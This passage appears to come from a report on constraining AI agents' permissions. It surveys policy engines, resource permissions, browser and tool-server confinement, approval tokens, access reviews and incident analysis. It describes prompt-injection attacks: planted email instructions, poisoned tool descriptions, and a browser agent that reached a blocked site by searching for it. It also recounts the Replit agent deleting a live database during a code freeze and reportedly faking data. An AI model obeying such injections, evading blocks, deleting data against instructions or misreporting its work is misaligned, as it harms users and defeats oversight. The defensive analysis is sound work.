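Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, put the check between the agent and its tools. A Progent policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments. The conditions can compare numbers, look for a value in a list, measure a list's length or match a text pattern, and "and", "or" and "not" can combine them. In simplified form, the rules for invoice 2217 could be:

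```
forbid  create_draft   when  amount > 5000
allow   create_draft   when  supplier = "418" and amount = 3200
allow   send_message   when  to = "accounts-team"
```

When the agent proposes a call, Progent checks the rules for that tool, starting with those that forbid calls. The first rule whose conditions hold decides whether the call runs. If no rule's conditions hold, Progent blocks the call. It blocks a draft for €4,900 because no rule allows it. Each rule can also specify whether Progent responds to a refusal by stopping the agent, asking the user or returning a message that explains the problem so the agent can continue with the rest of its task. The check doesn't use a language model, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same result.

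A language model writes the initial policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to do whatever is on a to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails on Slack, so the agent needs more tools. One of those emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Both the to-do list and the planted instruction reach the agent through its tools, and the model that updates the policy could accept either as a reason to grant more access.

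Progent therefore compares the old and new policies with a solver, a program that can prove whether one set of conditions implies another. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a change from P to P′ takes effect automatically only when

```
A(P′) ⊆ A(P)
```

The new policy must not allow any call that the old one blocked. Limiting the Slack message to one recipient passes this test. Changing `amount = 3200` to `amount <= 5000` fails it, even if the same update removes the messaging tool, and Progent then requires approval. The solver can't determine whether an expansion is legitimate, so someone must review both a genuine request for a part delivery and a forger's request for €4,900.

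The main tests used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, both to run the agent and to write its policies. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), another set of simulated attacks, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the ASB attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task needed.

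For those results, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. When they kept the first policy throughout, 2.5% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded. Fewer succeeded with updates, even with every expansion approved, because many updates narrowed the policy. Refusing all expansions lowered the rate further, and manual review brought it to zero. That zero depends on the assumption that the reviewer would never allow payments to just anyone or approve a malicious address.

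Progent made less difference with newer models, which resisted more attacks without it. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it. Shi and colleagues also tried three adaptive attacks, including one with an instruction for the updating model to allow every tool, but the success rate rose only slightly.

Progent did worse in the PRISM trials, where agents under it still carried out high-risk actions in about a fifth of injection cases. That measure counts more than completed attacks, but it suggests that a policy fitted to a task can still leave dangerous tools available. Shi and colleagues' AgentDojo setup also always allowed non-sensitive read-only tools, so its results provide little evidence about agents that read too much.

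*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes Progent for depending on correct and complete policies, which people find hard to write. It adds that a hostile tool result could cause an update to relax the rules. The solver flags any such relaxation, so this mostly affects companies that approve expansions automatically, but the difficulty of writing good policies remains. Progent's rules also check each call's arguments separately and keep no running total, so they can't replace the daily limit on drafts.

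### AC4A: from calls to the things they affect

Rules about tools have to cover every tool that can do the same thing. If the invoice agent can change a supplier's record through a form, a database command and a web page, someone has to write three rules and remember to add a fourth when the agent gets a new tool that can do it too. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to the resources instead.

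An application describes its resources as a tree, such as a calendar divided into years, months and days. It also supplies a function that takes a proposed call, with its arguments, and returns the permissions the call needs. AC4A subtracts the agent's permissions from those and allows the call only if none are left. For example, an agent with permission only to read June 2026 can look up free days in that month, but it can't read July or add an event on 29 June.

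Sharma and Grossman demonstrate this with a flight booking that uses Outlook's calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. The agent needs the user's permission to search flights, another permission to book flight DL 1847 and a third to read the credit card. The same permissions apply when the agent uses web pages instead of APIs. AC4A covers the forbidden parts of a page with dark boxes before the agent sees the page.

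This approach could show administrators that a draft can lead to a payment in the nightly run. Because the company pays small drafts the same night, whoever writes the payment system's function could make create_draft require two permissions, one to add a draft and one to pay that supplier. An administrator who never meant to let the agent pay anyone would then discover the problem when AC4A first refused the call. But AC4A can't independently check the function. If the function lists only January for a call that reads until mid-February, AC4A will allow the call for an agent that has permission to read only January.

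AC4A also can't yet express "a checkout under $200" except by treating small and large checkouts as separate resources. Its permissions last until someone removes them, so an agent that received permission to change one event could later use it to delete another on the same date. On web pages, anything the configuration doesn't cover stays visible, and a redesign can break a configuration that someone outside the company wrote. The case studies show that the checks work as designed, but Sharma and Grossman didn't measure how often the checks stop attacks or interrupt useful work.

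### Confining the browser and the tool server

For agents that use a screen, rules about clicks are hard to write, and blocking particular addresses doesn't work well either. In *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025), a browser agent that was blocked from going directly to a forbidden site searched for it and clicked on the result.

ceLLMate checks the requests that the browser sends to websites instead. A click on "Place order" may be at any position on the page, but it produces a recognizable request to the shop's server. The website's developers, or another trusted party, publish a map from requests to actions such as "view cart" and "place order". A policy then allows, denies or sets conditions on each action, for example a purchase limit of $50. Because an agent could get around that limit by buying two carts of $49 each, ceLLMate can also count purchases and allow only one.

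Meng and colleagues wrote 12 scripts that attacked GitLab as if an attacker had taken full control of the agent. The scripts tried actions such as deleting projects and creating access tokens, while the policy allowed only reading and writing issues. ceLLMate blocked all 12. This is a good test of whether the agent can evade the check, but every attack needed a forbidden action. ceLLMate would not stop an agent from posting a secret in a permitted comment. In a separate test, it increased page loading time by 7.25% to 15.0%, depending on the size of the map.

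The map has to be complete, because an action missing from it gets no better protection than before. ceLLMate also doesn't check traffic over WebSockets, a kind of open connection that many sites use for live updates. A company whose accounting website saves changes over WebSockets would need a check in the accounting system.

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) restricts the server that receives the tool call. Many MCP servers run as ordinary programs on the user's computer and can do anything the user can. AgentBound puts each server in a container, an isolated environment with its own limits on files and network access. A short file called a manifest lists the kinds of access the server needs, such as reading files or connecting to the internet. The user then approves the exact folders and addresses when the server runs.

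Suppose a documentation agent uses one server to read code and another to fetch web pages. An attacker changes a tool's description to instruct the agent to overwrite each file and send its contents to a malicious site. Even if the agent obeys, both attempts fail because the container gives the first server read-only access to the code and lets the second connect only to the documentation site.

Bühler and colleagues generated manifests for 296 popular servers and sent 96 of them to the developers. Those who replied judged 80.9% correct as written. The errors in the rest matter because a manifest can grant too much access as well as too little. The added delay averaged 0.6 milliseconds. The prototype covers files, environment variables and network connections, but not yet cameras, microphones or the clipboard. It also installs the server's software before applying the network limits, so they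 don't restrict code that runs during installation.

For the invoice company, a container could let the payment tools contact only the payment system. But it couldn't block forged drafts without also blocking proper ones, because both go to the same address.

### Bounded Agents: what the session has already done

Calls that are each permitted can still add up to something the user never authorized. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) points out that an attacker can exploit this without defeating the check on any single call. ceLLMate's purchase counter deals with one such case. Muruaga's Bounded Agents uses the call history in every decision.

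The software outside the model keeps a signed record of the session. It holds the declared purpose, the permissions, the actions so far and six ceilings, set at the start:

- how many times agents may pass the work on
- the total damage that the resources involved could cause
- the number of irreversible effects
- the sensitivity of the data
- combinations of actions across different areas of the business
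- computing cost

When one agent hands work to another, the helper gets only the permissions that both its role and the first agent's scope allow. It inherits every forbidden combination from both, along with the session's usage so far. So if someone has listed the combination as forbidden, a helper that reads attachments can't send them outside the company after another agent has handed it a confidential file.

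To test this without relying on the model to fall for an attack, Muruaga had his software insert the attacker's call after the agent's first legitimate one. On AgentDojo, data theft succeeded in 75% to 100% of cases without Bounded Agents, depending on the area of work, and in none with it. Comparing actions with the declared purpose cut the success rate of destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0% and of manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1%. Some manipulation is expected to remain because Bounded Agents leaves it to other tools to check the arguments of individual calls. For example, a payment to the wrong account can have the right purpose and the right type of action.

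That makes it useful alongside Progent, whose rules do check arguments. The added delay shouldn't prevent a company from using both. Muruaga found that 99% of decisions took 0.24 milliseconds or less on an otherwise idle machine. Surapani and colleagues expect fuller checks, which also consider the task and the source of each argument, to take tens or hundreds of milliseconds. Both delays are short compared with the time a model usually needs to choose its next step.

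The ceiling on irreversible effects could limit the invoice agent to four drafts, provided someone had classified a draft as irreversible.

### Between the check and the effect

The invoice agent creates a draft at 10 a.m., and the bank sends the money that night. Even if the morning check was correct, circumstances may have changed by then.

**The object can change before the action runs.** The company's policy sends money to the account in the supplier's record. If a fraudster persuades an employee to change that record at 3 p.m., the nightly run will pay the new account. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called ZTAC that identifies the exact object before deciding whether to allow an operation, then confirms at the moment of use that the operation still reaches that object. The payment system could similarly save the account number with the draft and hold the payment if the number has changed.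 Meng and colleagues encountered a similar problem over a shorter interval. A shop's page may still show the old total just after the agent adds an item, so ceLLMate slows the agent down until the page updates.

An agent may queue a report at noon for delivery at six, and the recipient may leave the project in between. Zhou and Zhang point out that checking the first call can't cover such delays. The mail system has to check the recipient again when it sends the message.

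If the payment system doesn't respond, the agent may repeat the request. A single-use token may not prevent this, because the agent could obtain a new token for the same decision. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) describes CapLease, which ties the permission to the user's act of confirmation. When a manager approves one draft, CapLease stores a lasting record of that approval with a limit of one use. A second request based on the same approval returns the same record, even from a new session or another agent, so the limit doesn't reset.

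The system also has to decide what counts as the same action. *AGATE* (2026) ties an approval to a hash of the exact tool and arguments, along with the session, an expiry time and the remaining uses. If the agent changes the amount, or even a comma in the payment note, after the manager approves the draft, the approval no longer applies and the manager has to approve the new draft. This is safe but annoying, so the company could leave the note out of the comparison, as long as the note can't affect where the money goes.

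**Someone withdraws the approval.** Suppose a manager approves a fifth draft of €4,900, then changes her mind an hour later after noticing that all five amounts are identical. Stopping the invoice agent won't remove the draft, which is already in the table. If the agent passed the work to a helper, the helper may also still be running. Zhou and Zhang want access control to track active helpers, pending operations and data that agents have already copied. Shah and Kathrotia note that rewinding the agent's conversation doesn't undo what the agent has already done, because it doesn't recall requests that have left the system.

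They cite work in which holding outside actions in a staging area until they passed a check reduced irreversible mistakes. The invoice company could use its table this way, since drafts already wait there until night. The nightly run could recheck each draft's approval, supplier account and order before paying, which would catch the changed bank details and the manager's change of mind. This would probably help the company more than any further check on the agent.

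### Asking a person

All of these systems eventually reach a case that their rules can't settle. AC4A lets the user choose how to handle it: the agent can ask for the permission, look for a way around it, or have a model work out the permission for the user to confirm. A setting called "YOLO" grants whatever the model asks for, which Sharma and Grossman say isn't secure.

Approval works only if the person reads the request, and there is little evidence about whether people do. The coding agent's users approved 93% of its prompts. They may have stopped reading, or the requests they approved may have been reasonable. To find out, someone would have to mix bad requests in with good ones and count how many were approved. Muruaga simulated the approvals in his tests, and Shi and colleagues assumed a careful reviewer, so neither result shows how carefully a busy clerk would read requests.

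The evidence on delay is also indirect. When Muruaga treated every request for approval as refused, agents completed 5.3 percentage points fewer tasks than with simulated approvals. That is roughly what the company would lose if nobody answered in time. The figure doesn't include work that arrives late or the clerk's own time.

The usual reply is to require approval only for consequential actions. Surapani and colleagues agree, and warn that too many prompts lead to mechanical approval, while with too few, a prompt may come only after the agent has prepared something irreversible. They consider the right balance an open research question. Progent's results suggest that the number of prompts can be small, since only 6% of its policy updates were expansions. However, these were short benchmark tasks, and the 6% excludes any consequential actions that a policy allowed from the start.

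The reply is sound, but it depends on knowing which actions are consequential. If every draft counts as consequential, a clerk who has approved sixty correct ones that day won't check the sixty-first carefully. It makes more sense to let the rules handle ordinary drafts and ask a person only about those that break a rule. Attackers can exploit this too. Surapani and colleagues worry that someone could flood an automated check with borderline requests, and fifty nearly correct invoices would overwhelm a manager in the same way. Limiting how many exceptions one supplier can cause in a day would help.

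The manager also needs to see more than "Allow this action?" Surapani and colleagues compare that prompt to the confused deputy, because the person can't see what authority she is lending. They would show her the operation, its arguments, the data involved and the sources that led to the request, and let her approve it once, narrow it or refuse. For the fifth draft, the screen should show the four earlier drafts of €4,900, the names of the people who placed the orders, and a notice that the bank will send the money tonight. If she has gone home, the draft should stay on hold, and the supplier can wait a day for payment.

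## Detecting access that is too broad

An enforcement point allows everything its policy permits, including operations that nobody meant to grant. To find those operations, a company has to compare what an agent may do, what it has done and what its task requires. Suppose nobody has reviewed the invoice agent since a developer connected its tools:

| | Operations | Where the company can find out |
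|---|---|---|
| Granted | 40 | roles, tokens and tool connections |
| Used in the past 90 days | 9 | logs |
| Needed | 7 | the accounts manual, the agent's owner, trials with tools removed |

Removing the 31 unused operations cuts the agent's permissions by 77.5%, and the company can do it without studying the task. The agent has used two of the remaining operations but doesn't need them. It sent mail outside the company twice to answer suppliers' questions, and it exported the whole supplier list to look up one supplier's number. If it keeps both operations, an instruction hidden in an invoice could still make it send the list to a stranger.

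Logs can't show that an agent needed what it used. The agent may have picked a convenient tool when a safer one would have worked, as in the PRISM trials. Logs also include operations caused by an attack. If a forged invoice had caused one of those two emails, a count of operations would include that email like any other.

People use little of their access too. Oso, a company that sells authorization software, examined 2.4 million users of business applications over 90 days. Its *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) found that corporate workers used less than 4% of the permissions they held. An agent that borrows an employee's login receives the unused permissions too. Oso also claims that agents routinely try all their capabilities. If so, usage is a poorer guide to need for agents than for people, because an agent may use a permission only to test it.

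### How a log-based analyser works

IAM Access Analyzer is AWS's tool for finding excess access. IAM stands for Identity and Access Management, the part of AWS that stores users, roles and permissions. The search for unused access works like this:

1. An administrator chooses which accounts to cover and sets a tracking period, the time after which AWS considers access unused. The default is 90 days.
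2. The analyser compares each role's and user's permissions with records of when they last used them.
3. It creates a finding for each unused role, key or password. For roles and users that are active, it lists permissions they haven't used, which can cover a whole service or a single action, according to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings*.
4. An administrator reviews the findings. The console links to the page for deleting an unused role or key. For an active role with spare permissions, it recommends a narrower policy that keeps the existing conditions.
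5. Each finding is active, archived or resolved. An active one becomes resolved automatically once somebody deletes the unused resource, as InfoQ (2023) reported when the feature was new.

The analyser can also write a policy from scratch, using CloudTrail, AWS's log of requests to its services. According to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation*, the generated policy doesn't identify individual actions on data, such as those on files in S3 storage. It also leaves out PassRole, because CloudTrail doesn't track it. PassRole lets an identity hand a role to another service, which then works with that role's permissions. An agent can gain a lot of authority this way, and an administrator who relies on the log won't see whether the agent has used PassRole.

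The invoice agent's mailbox and payment database may be outside AWS. The company would then have to collect their logs and make the comparison itself. This is simple if the logs record which agent acted, but if three agents share svc_finance, the logs show only their combined use.

A permission that is used can also be much too broad. Oso counts permission to read a type of record as used if someone reads a single one, and separately measures the share of records they open. Suppose the invoice agent may read 2,000 supplier records and opened 60 of them in 90 days. A search for unused permissions would not flag this permission, although the agent did not open 97% of the records in that time. A row-level rule that returns only the supplier on the current invoice would remove the excess access.

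### Short windows and rare tasks

The seven needed operations include messaging the accounts team, which the agent does only when an invoice has a problem. Suppose that happens about once a month, at random. The chance that a window of W days contains no such message is e^(−W/30), which comes to 79% for a week and 5% for 90 days. The same calculation for rarer tasks gives:

| How often the task needs the operation | No use in 7 days | No use in 90 days | No use in a year |
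|---|---|---|---|
| once a month | 79% | 5% | almost 0% |
| once a quarter | 93% | 37% | 2% |
| once a year | 98% | 78% | 37% |

A company that removed everything unused in the past week would therefore probably stop the agent from reporting problems. The tutorial in AWS's *Generating a policy based on access activity* selects the last seven days, though it also tells administrators to review and customize the result. A longer window isn't always available, because policy generation can read at most 90 days of logs, according to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer quotas*, and the 90-day period described in AWS's *Understanding unused access findings in Security Hub* is fixed.

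Many rare tasks recur on a schedule. If an agent closes the annual accounts in January, a November review of the previous 90 days will miss it. The company could keep its own logs for longer than a year, but then permissions that were last needed the previous winter would also look current. It is better to ask the owner about yearly tasks and issue those permissions in January with an expiry date, so that the agent doesn't hold them for the other eleven months.

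### Following what an agent can cause

Usage analysis wouldn't flag the invoice agent's permission to create drafts, because the agent needs it and uses it every day. The permission is dangerous because of the nightly run. Reachability analysis looks for this kind of indirect authority by treating the company's systems as a graph. Each identity, resource and program is a point, and a link runs from one point to another when the first can make the second do something. Software then follows the links outward from the agent.

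If an administrator asks which agents can cause a bank payment, the answer then includes the invoice agent, even though it has no permission to pay. Each link should also include its limits, such as €5,000 per draft and the supplier's registered account. Without these limits, almost every agent in a company with many connected systems can appear to reach almost everything.

Existing tools cover part of this. AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work* describes an internal access analysis that combines all applicable policies to determine which identities can reach selected resources. It could reveal that a storage folder's own policy lets an agent read bank statements. But the analysis works from access policies, and the rule that pays small drafts overnight is in a scheduled job's settings, so someone has to add that link by hand, using the downstream services listed in the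 agent's record.

### Permissions that combine across agents

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, extends reachability to groups of agents. The July paper proposes to measure what an agent could do if its permissions were combined with those of every agent it can influence. The method needs only a description of the company's systems, so a company can use it before any agent runs:

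1. Arrange the company's resources in a tree, from the whole company down through divisions and departments to single resources, and label them by sensitivity.
2. Calculate the distance between every two actions, using the formula below.
3. Look for pairs of agents that "meet". Two agents meet if one can write to a resource that the other can read, or if they can send each other messages. Parisel treats messages as influence in both directions, because even a reply can contain a prompt injection.
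4. Draw a link from one agent to the other if their actions are far enough apart. For a shared resource, this means the largest distance between anything the first can write and anything the second can read. For messages, it means the largest distance between any of their actions.
5. Add together the actions of each agent and of all the agents it can reach through links. Parisel calls the total the agent's effective autonomy.

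The distance between actions a and b is

```
d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2D + 1)
```

D is the tree depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, with the whole company at depth 0. F is between 1 and 2 and depends on the more sensitive of the two resources. Two actions on the same resource have a distance of zero.

A system satisfies "least autonomy" if no agent's effective autonomy contains two actions further apart than a set limit, someone has authorized every link, and no two agents are in a position to collude. Two agents are in that position, whatever their intentions, if one can approve the other's access and either can influence the other, or if a link lets them reach two areas that the company wants to keep apart.

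Parisel works through an example with ten invented agents. A sensitive action in Finance and one in Engineering are 1.75 × 1/8 = 0.21875 apart, and Parisel uses that figure as the threshold for a link. The budget is 0.5. Two agents exceed it with their own permissions, at 0.875, so reviewing each agent separately could have found them. The method also flags two pairs in which both agents are within the budget. In one pair, the first agent requests access to a release and writes the evidence that the second reads before deciding whether to grant it, so the first can influence the decision on its own request.

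The example shows that the method can find combinations that a review of one agent at a time would miss. Parisel didn't test it on a real company, so nobody knows how many harmless pairs it would flag. The computing is quick, since 100 agents with 40 actions each give fewer than 16 million pairs of actions to compare. Describing the company accurately would take much longer, because someone has to label the resources and record which approvals release which access.

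The threshold could also miss the pairs that matter most to an accounts department, because distance on an organization chart is a weak substitute for the damage two agents could do together. Suppose the invoice company adds a second agent that approves drafts over €5,000 after reading the invoice agent's notes on them. This is the same problem as in Parisel's example. But if everything the first agent can write and the second can read is in Finance, the largest distance in Parisel's tree is 1.75 × 1/32, or about 0.055, which is well below the threshold. The method therefore draws no link and never checks the pair for collusion. The company could lower the threshold, but it would then have more links to review.

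Parisel acknowledges other limits. The distance doesn't depend on the type of operation, so reading a record and deleting it count as the same place. The model also ignores time and the state of a workflow, so it can't represent a rule that a manager must approve a payment before it goes out. To include the nightly run, the company would have to enter it as if it were another agent.

### Permission drift

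An agent's access can become too broad through permission drift, the gradual widening of the gap between what someone approved and what the agent can do now. *How workflow changes increase agent security exposure* (Help Net Security, 2026), an opinion piece by Gal Nakash of the security company Reco, gives the example of an agent that summarizes support tickets. Security had approved the ticketing platform before it had any AI features. A month after the agent starts, an administrator connects another repository to improve its answers. Then the employee who created the agent changes jobs, while an automation keeps sending it customers' emails. Each step has a sensible reason, but nobody has approved the agent's resulting access.

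AWS notes that permissions teams add after access errors also cause drift if nobody removes them. An agent with a borrowed identity can gain permissions even if nobody changes the agent, because it inherits the permissions attached to that identity, as the Cloud Security Alliance points out. If the clerk whose login it uses moves to payroll and is given access to payroll data, the agent gets that access too.

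The company can detect most overly broad access by comparing the agent's current access with its approved record every night. The comparison should cover every change that needs a new approval, not only changes to permissions. With only the quarterly review that AWS recommends, a permission added the day after a review would go unchecked for three months. Comparing two lists takes very little computing time, so there is little reason to wait for a quarterly review.

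If the software compares each month's list with the previous month's, an agent that gains one operation a month can go from seven operations to 19 in a year without any comparison showing more than one addition. Comparing the current list with the approved record would show all 12.

Checking policies before they take effect can prevent some drift. AWS offers custom checks that compare a proposed policy with a company's own security standards. The invoice company could use one to reject any policy that lets an agent edit suppliers' bank details, even one that an administrator wrote in a hurry to clear an error.

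### Calls that the system should refuse

Lists of permissions describe what should happen. To find out what does happen, the company can use the agent's real credentials to make calls that its policy forbids:

| Test call | Expected result |
|---|---|
| create a draft with no matching order | refused |
| create a second draft for the same order | refused |
| create a draft that takes the day's total over €20,000 | held for a manager |
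| change a test supplier's bank details | refused |
| email an outside address that the company owns | refused |
| create a correct draft for a test order | allowed |

The test includes the last call because an expired token would make all the others fail, and the test would then appear to pass. The test should use invented suppliers, and someone should put a hold on any draft it creates. Otherwise, a failed test could lead to a real payment overnight.

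A script should send the test calls, because a model might decline to make them and leave the enforcement point untested. The script should send each call both through the agent's usual route and directly to the payment system. If the usual route blocks a call that the payment system accepts, any other program with the same credential can make that call directly.

One attempt per rule is usually enough when ordinary code makes the decision, because the same call gets the same answer. A check that relies on a language model needs many more attempts. Even if it refuses 100 out of 100, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. An attacker would also choose the wording more carefully than a test script does.

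### Behavioural alerts

While these methods find access that an agent shouldn't have, behavioural alerts look for signs that it is misusing access it has. The consultancy Deloitte lists unusual tool use, unusual data access, attempts to gain privileges, departures from the goal and unexpected interactions between systems. An alert might go off when the invoice agent reads 300 supplier records in a run that normally needs one.

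The difficulty is that bad runs are rare. Suppose the agent completes 10,000 runs, of which five are bad. The detector catches 90% of bad runs and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Ordinary runs | about 100 | about 9,895 | 9,995 |

Only about one alert in 23 is real. If each alert takes 15 minutes to check, someone would spend 26 hours finding four or five bad runs, and would probably start to skim the alerts well before the end. A better detection rate would hardly help, because catching all five bad runs would still leave 100 false alarms. To make half the alerts real, the company would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1% to about 0.045%.

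Requiring two different signals before raising an alert could bring it close to that. If both had the same error rates and were independent, about four bad runs and one ordinary run would trigger both. In practice they wouldn't be independent, because an unusual but legitimate invoice could make the agent both read more records and use its tools in a strange order.

Narrow permissions make alerts more useful. If the agent has only the seven operations it needs, the enforcement point can block and log every attempt to use another one. Some of those attempts will be harmless experiments, and the blocked ones do no damage, so a person can review them in the morning. Alerts about permitted operations are more urgent because those operations go through. An alert about a suspicious draft is useful if someone sees it before the nightly run, but an alert about an email to a stranger usually arrives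 after the email has been sent.

### What companies report about their own access

Two surveys from 2026 asked companies how well they control their agents. Illumio, which sells software that divides networks into segments, published one of them. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) and *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) both report on that survey. The research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) conducted the other for Cequence Security, which sells protection for applications and agents. Both sponsors benefit if companies worry about controlling their agents.

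| | Illumio | EMA, for Cequence |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in 10 markets | 202 IT and security leaders at organizations with at least 1,000 employees, deploying or evaluating agents |
| Confidence | 84% claim visibility into how AI systems access data and systems | 94% are very or somewhat confident that their agents have no more access than needed |
| Practice | 49% can see and audit every action an agent takes | 33% give new agents only the access their task requires |
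| Trouble in the company | 76% had an AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year | 65% had an agent act outside its intended scope or authorized access |

The 84% and 49% come from differently worded questions, so the 35-point gap doesn't mean that a third of the companies were wrong about themselves. A company could truthfully claim visibility because it records which databases its agents open, without recording each tool call. The second figure is more relevant after an incident. If the invoice company knows that invoice_agent added 30 drafts last night but can't tell which invoices led to them, it can't investigate, even though it has visibility in the first sense.

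Illumio's 76% covers a wide range of events. According to Lagonsin, 35% of respondents reported AI advice that would have made their organization less secure had anyone acted on it, which has little to do with permissions. Events more closely related to overbroad access were less common. AI had connected to systems without security approval at 26% of the organizations, reached data it shouldn't have at 24%, and produced or triggered an unauthorized action at 24%.

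Only 25% of respondents named explicitly defined permitted actions as one of their two main controls, the lowest share for any control, according to Zorz. This is odd, because 69% agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than trying to predict every threat. But respondents could name only two controls, so some of the other 75% may also define permitted actions.

The EMA figures suggest more overconfidence. The 94% and the 33% come from different questions, one about the agents a company has and the other about how it sets up new ones. They don't quite contradict each other, although Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* presents them that way, because a company might grant broad access at first and reduce it later. However, TechInformed reports that 38% give agents broad standing access and review it periodically. Because the percentages must also overlap, at least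 61% of respondents were confident in their agents' access without saying that new agents received only what they needed, and at least 59% were confident although an agent had already acted out of scope.

The 65% combines 29% who reported measurable impact with 36% who reported a near miss, which may be a case where the controls worked. The sample is also small, with 202 respondents, 71% of whom worked for organizations headquartered in North America. Even if EMA had chosen the respondents at random, the 33% would have a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points either way.

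Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, also reports that 32.2% of respondents could detect and contain an out-of-scope action automatically within minutes, while 54.5% needed hours and manual work. Just over 46% couldn't easily produce a complete record of one agent's activity over the previous 30 days, so they would struggle to do even the usage analysis described above.

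According to TechInformed, the survey asked what had happened to most of the agent pilots that didn't reach production. Of the respondents, 19% said they were paused and 12% said they were discontinued or abandoned. Cequence says that 31% of agent pilots have been paused indefinitely, discontinued or abandoned, many with working credentials, but the 31% is a share of respondents, not of pilots. The credentials are a concern either way, because an abandoned pilot has no daily users to notice when it does something strange.

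### When a finding becomes a governance failure

Every company that looks for excess access will find some, and finding it is a sign that the review works. It becomes a governance failure when the company knows about the excess, or could know from records it already has, and nobody has the duty to remove it, a deadline for doing so, or the power to do it. One missing element is enough to leave the invoice agent with its supplier export:

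| What is missing | What happens to the finding |
|---|---|
| Duty | It stays on a dashboard. Accounts assumes that security is dealing with it, and security assumes the reverse. |
| Deadline | The head of accounts agrees that the export should go, but wants to wait until things are quieter. |
| Power | She wants it gone today, but only the finance systems team can change the role, and it has other priorities. |

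The words "could know" matter because without them a company could avoid failure by never looking. Anyone who compared the invoice agent's tool list with the accounts manual would find the 33 spare operations in an afternoon. But if a supplier secretly adds a function to its software and no record shows the change, the company has a security problem but hasn't yet neglected a finding.

Responsibility for an agent is often unclear. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, only 15% of organizations had a defined owner for more than three quarters of their agents. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio told Zorz that the business leader who approved an agent's use should own the outcome, while the head of security should own what it can access and how quickly someone can stop it. This division is workable for the invoice agent if the head of accounts can require the finance systems team to act. Nakash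 makes a similar point about the support agent, whose creator has moved to another department. Listing someone as the owner provides little accountability if that person can no longer decide what access the agent should have.

Deadlines slip because, as Nandakumara says, companies don't want to disrupt a useful agent. They plan to restrict it once they understand it better, but "that day rarely comes". Automation can make the delay less visible. AWS's *Dynamically generate an IAM policy with IAM Access Analyzer* describes a scheduled process that writes a new policy from recent activity and stores it in a code repository, but doesn't apply it to the role. A company could run this process for a year and accumulate narrower policies while the agent kept its original one.

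A company may also decide to keep some excess access, for example because the only alternative is a week of manual work. This is acceptable if someone with the authority to accept the risk does so in writing, with a reason and an end date. Archiving the finding without those details only removes it from the list of open findings.

### From finding to narrowed permission

The two used but unneeded operations take more care than the 31 unused ones, because removing them changes how the agent works. The company could handle the supplier export as follows:

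1. **Record the finding.** It should state the permission, the evidence, the period the logs cover and what the agent could cause with it. Here, the agent exported the list four times in 90 days and can also send mail outside the company.
2. **Assign it.** The head of accounts decides whether the task needs the export, and a named person in finance systems makes the change. The deadline depends on the possible harm. A day is reasonable for anything that can move money or send data out, and a month for an unused permission to read harmless records.
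3. **Contain it.** If the harm could be serious, the enforcement point blocks the operation while people decide. For the export, the inconvenience is small.
4. **Check the need.** The logs show that the agent wanted a supplier's number each time. The owner confirms that no quarterly or yearly task uses the export.
5. **Replace it with something narrower.** The agent receives an operation that looks up one supplier by name. For the outside mail, it could instead pass suppliers' questions to the accounts team, which it is already allowed to message.
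6. **Remove the old permission everywhere.** This includes the role, the tool connection, any token that is still valid, and any template or shared account that could give it back.
7. **Test again.** The export has to fail through the agent and directly at the supplier database. The seven needed operations have to work, including on a duplicate invoice and one with a problem to report. The company then repeats the reachability analysis, in case a helper agent can still export the list on request.
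8. **Close the finding.** Only now does someone update the agent's record, so that the nightly comparison treats any return of the export as drift.

The company can remove the 31 unused operations in one batch after asking the owner about rare tasks. It should keep the old settings for a while, since a task nobody remembered may fail later. If one does, the company should restore only the operation that task needs and give it an expiry date. Restoring the whole batch would be quicker, but it would also let the agent edit suppliers' bank details again.

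## Which control would have stopped documented incidents

Real incidents are a harder test of these controls than the invoice company, which is invented and can be written so that its controls work. The five incidents discussed here, from 2025 and 2026, are two database deletions, a theft of customer records, a flaw that researchers found before any known attacker used it, and a record-setting cryptocurrency theft.

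For each incident, we add one control at a time to the events as they happened and ask whether it would have stopped the harm, reduced it or made no difference. The controls are a data rule, a workflow rule, a narrower credential, a check on each call, and an access review some weeks earlier. A rule counts only if someone could have written it from the task alone, since anyone can write a rule against an attack they have already read about. Nobody has rerun these incidents, so the verdicts are inferences. The main exception is the incident at the identity company Okta, where the real attack tested a control.

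### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app on Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code. The agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Lemkin had already declared a freeze on code and actions. AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025), a copy of a report in The Register, adds that he had told the agent not to change any code without permission.

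The freeze was a sensible workflow rule, but it seems to have existed only as an instruction to the model, because nothing outside the model blocked the command. If the platform had enforced the freeze, the agent couldn't have deleted anything. Requiring Lemkin's approval for the deletion would also have worked, since he had just ordered the freeze and would hardly have agreed to delete anything.

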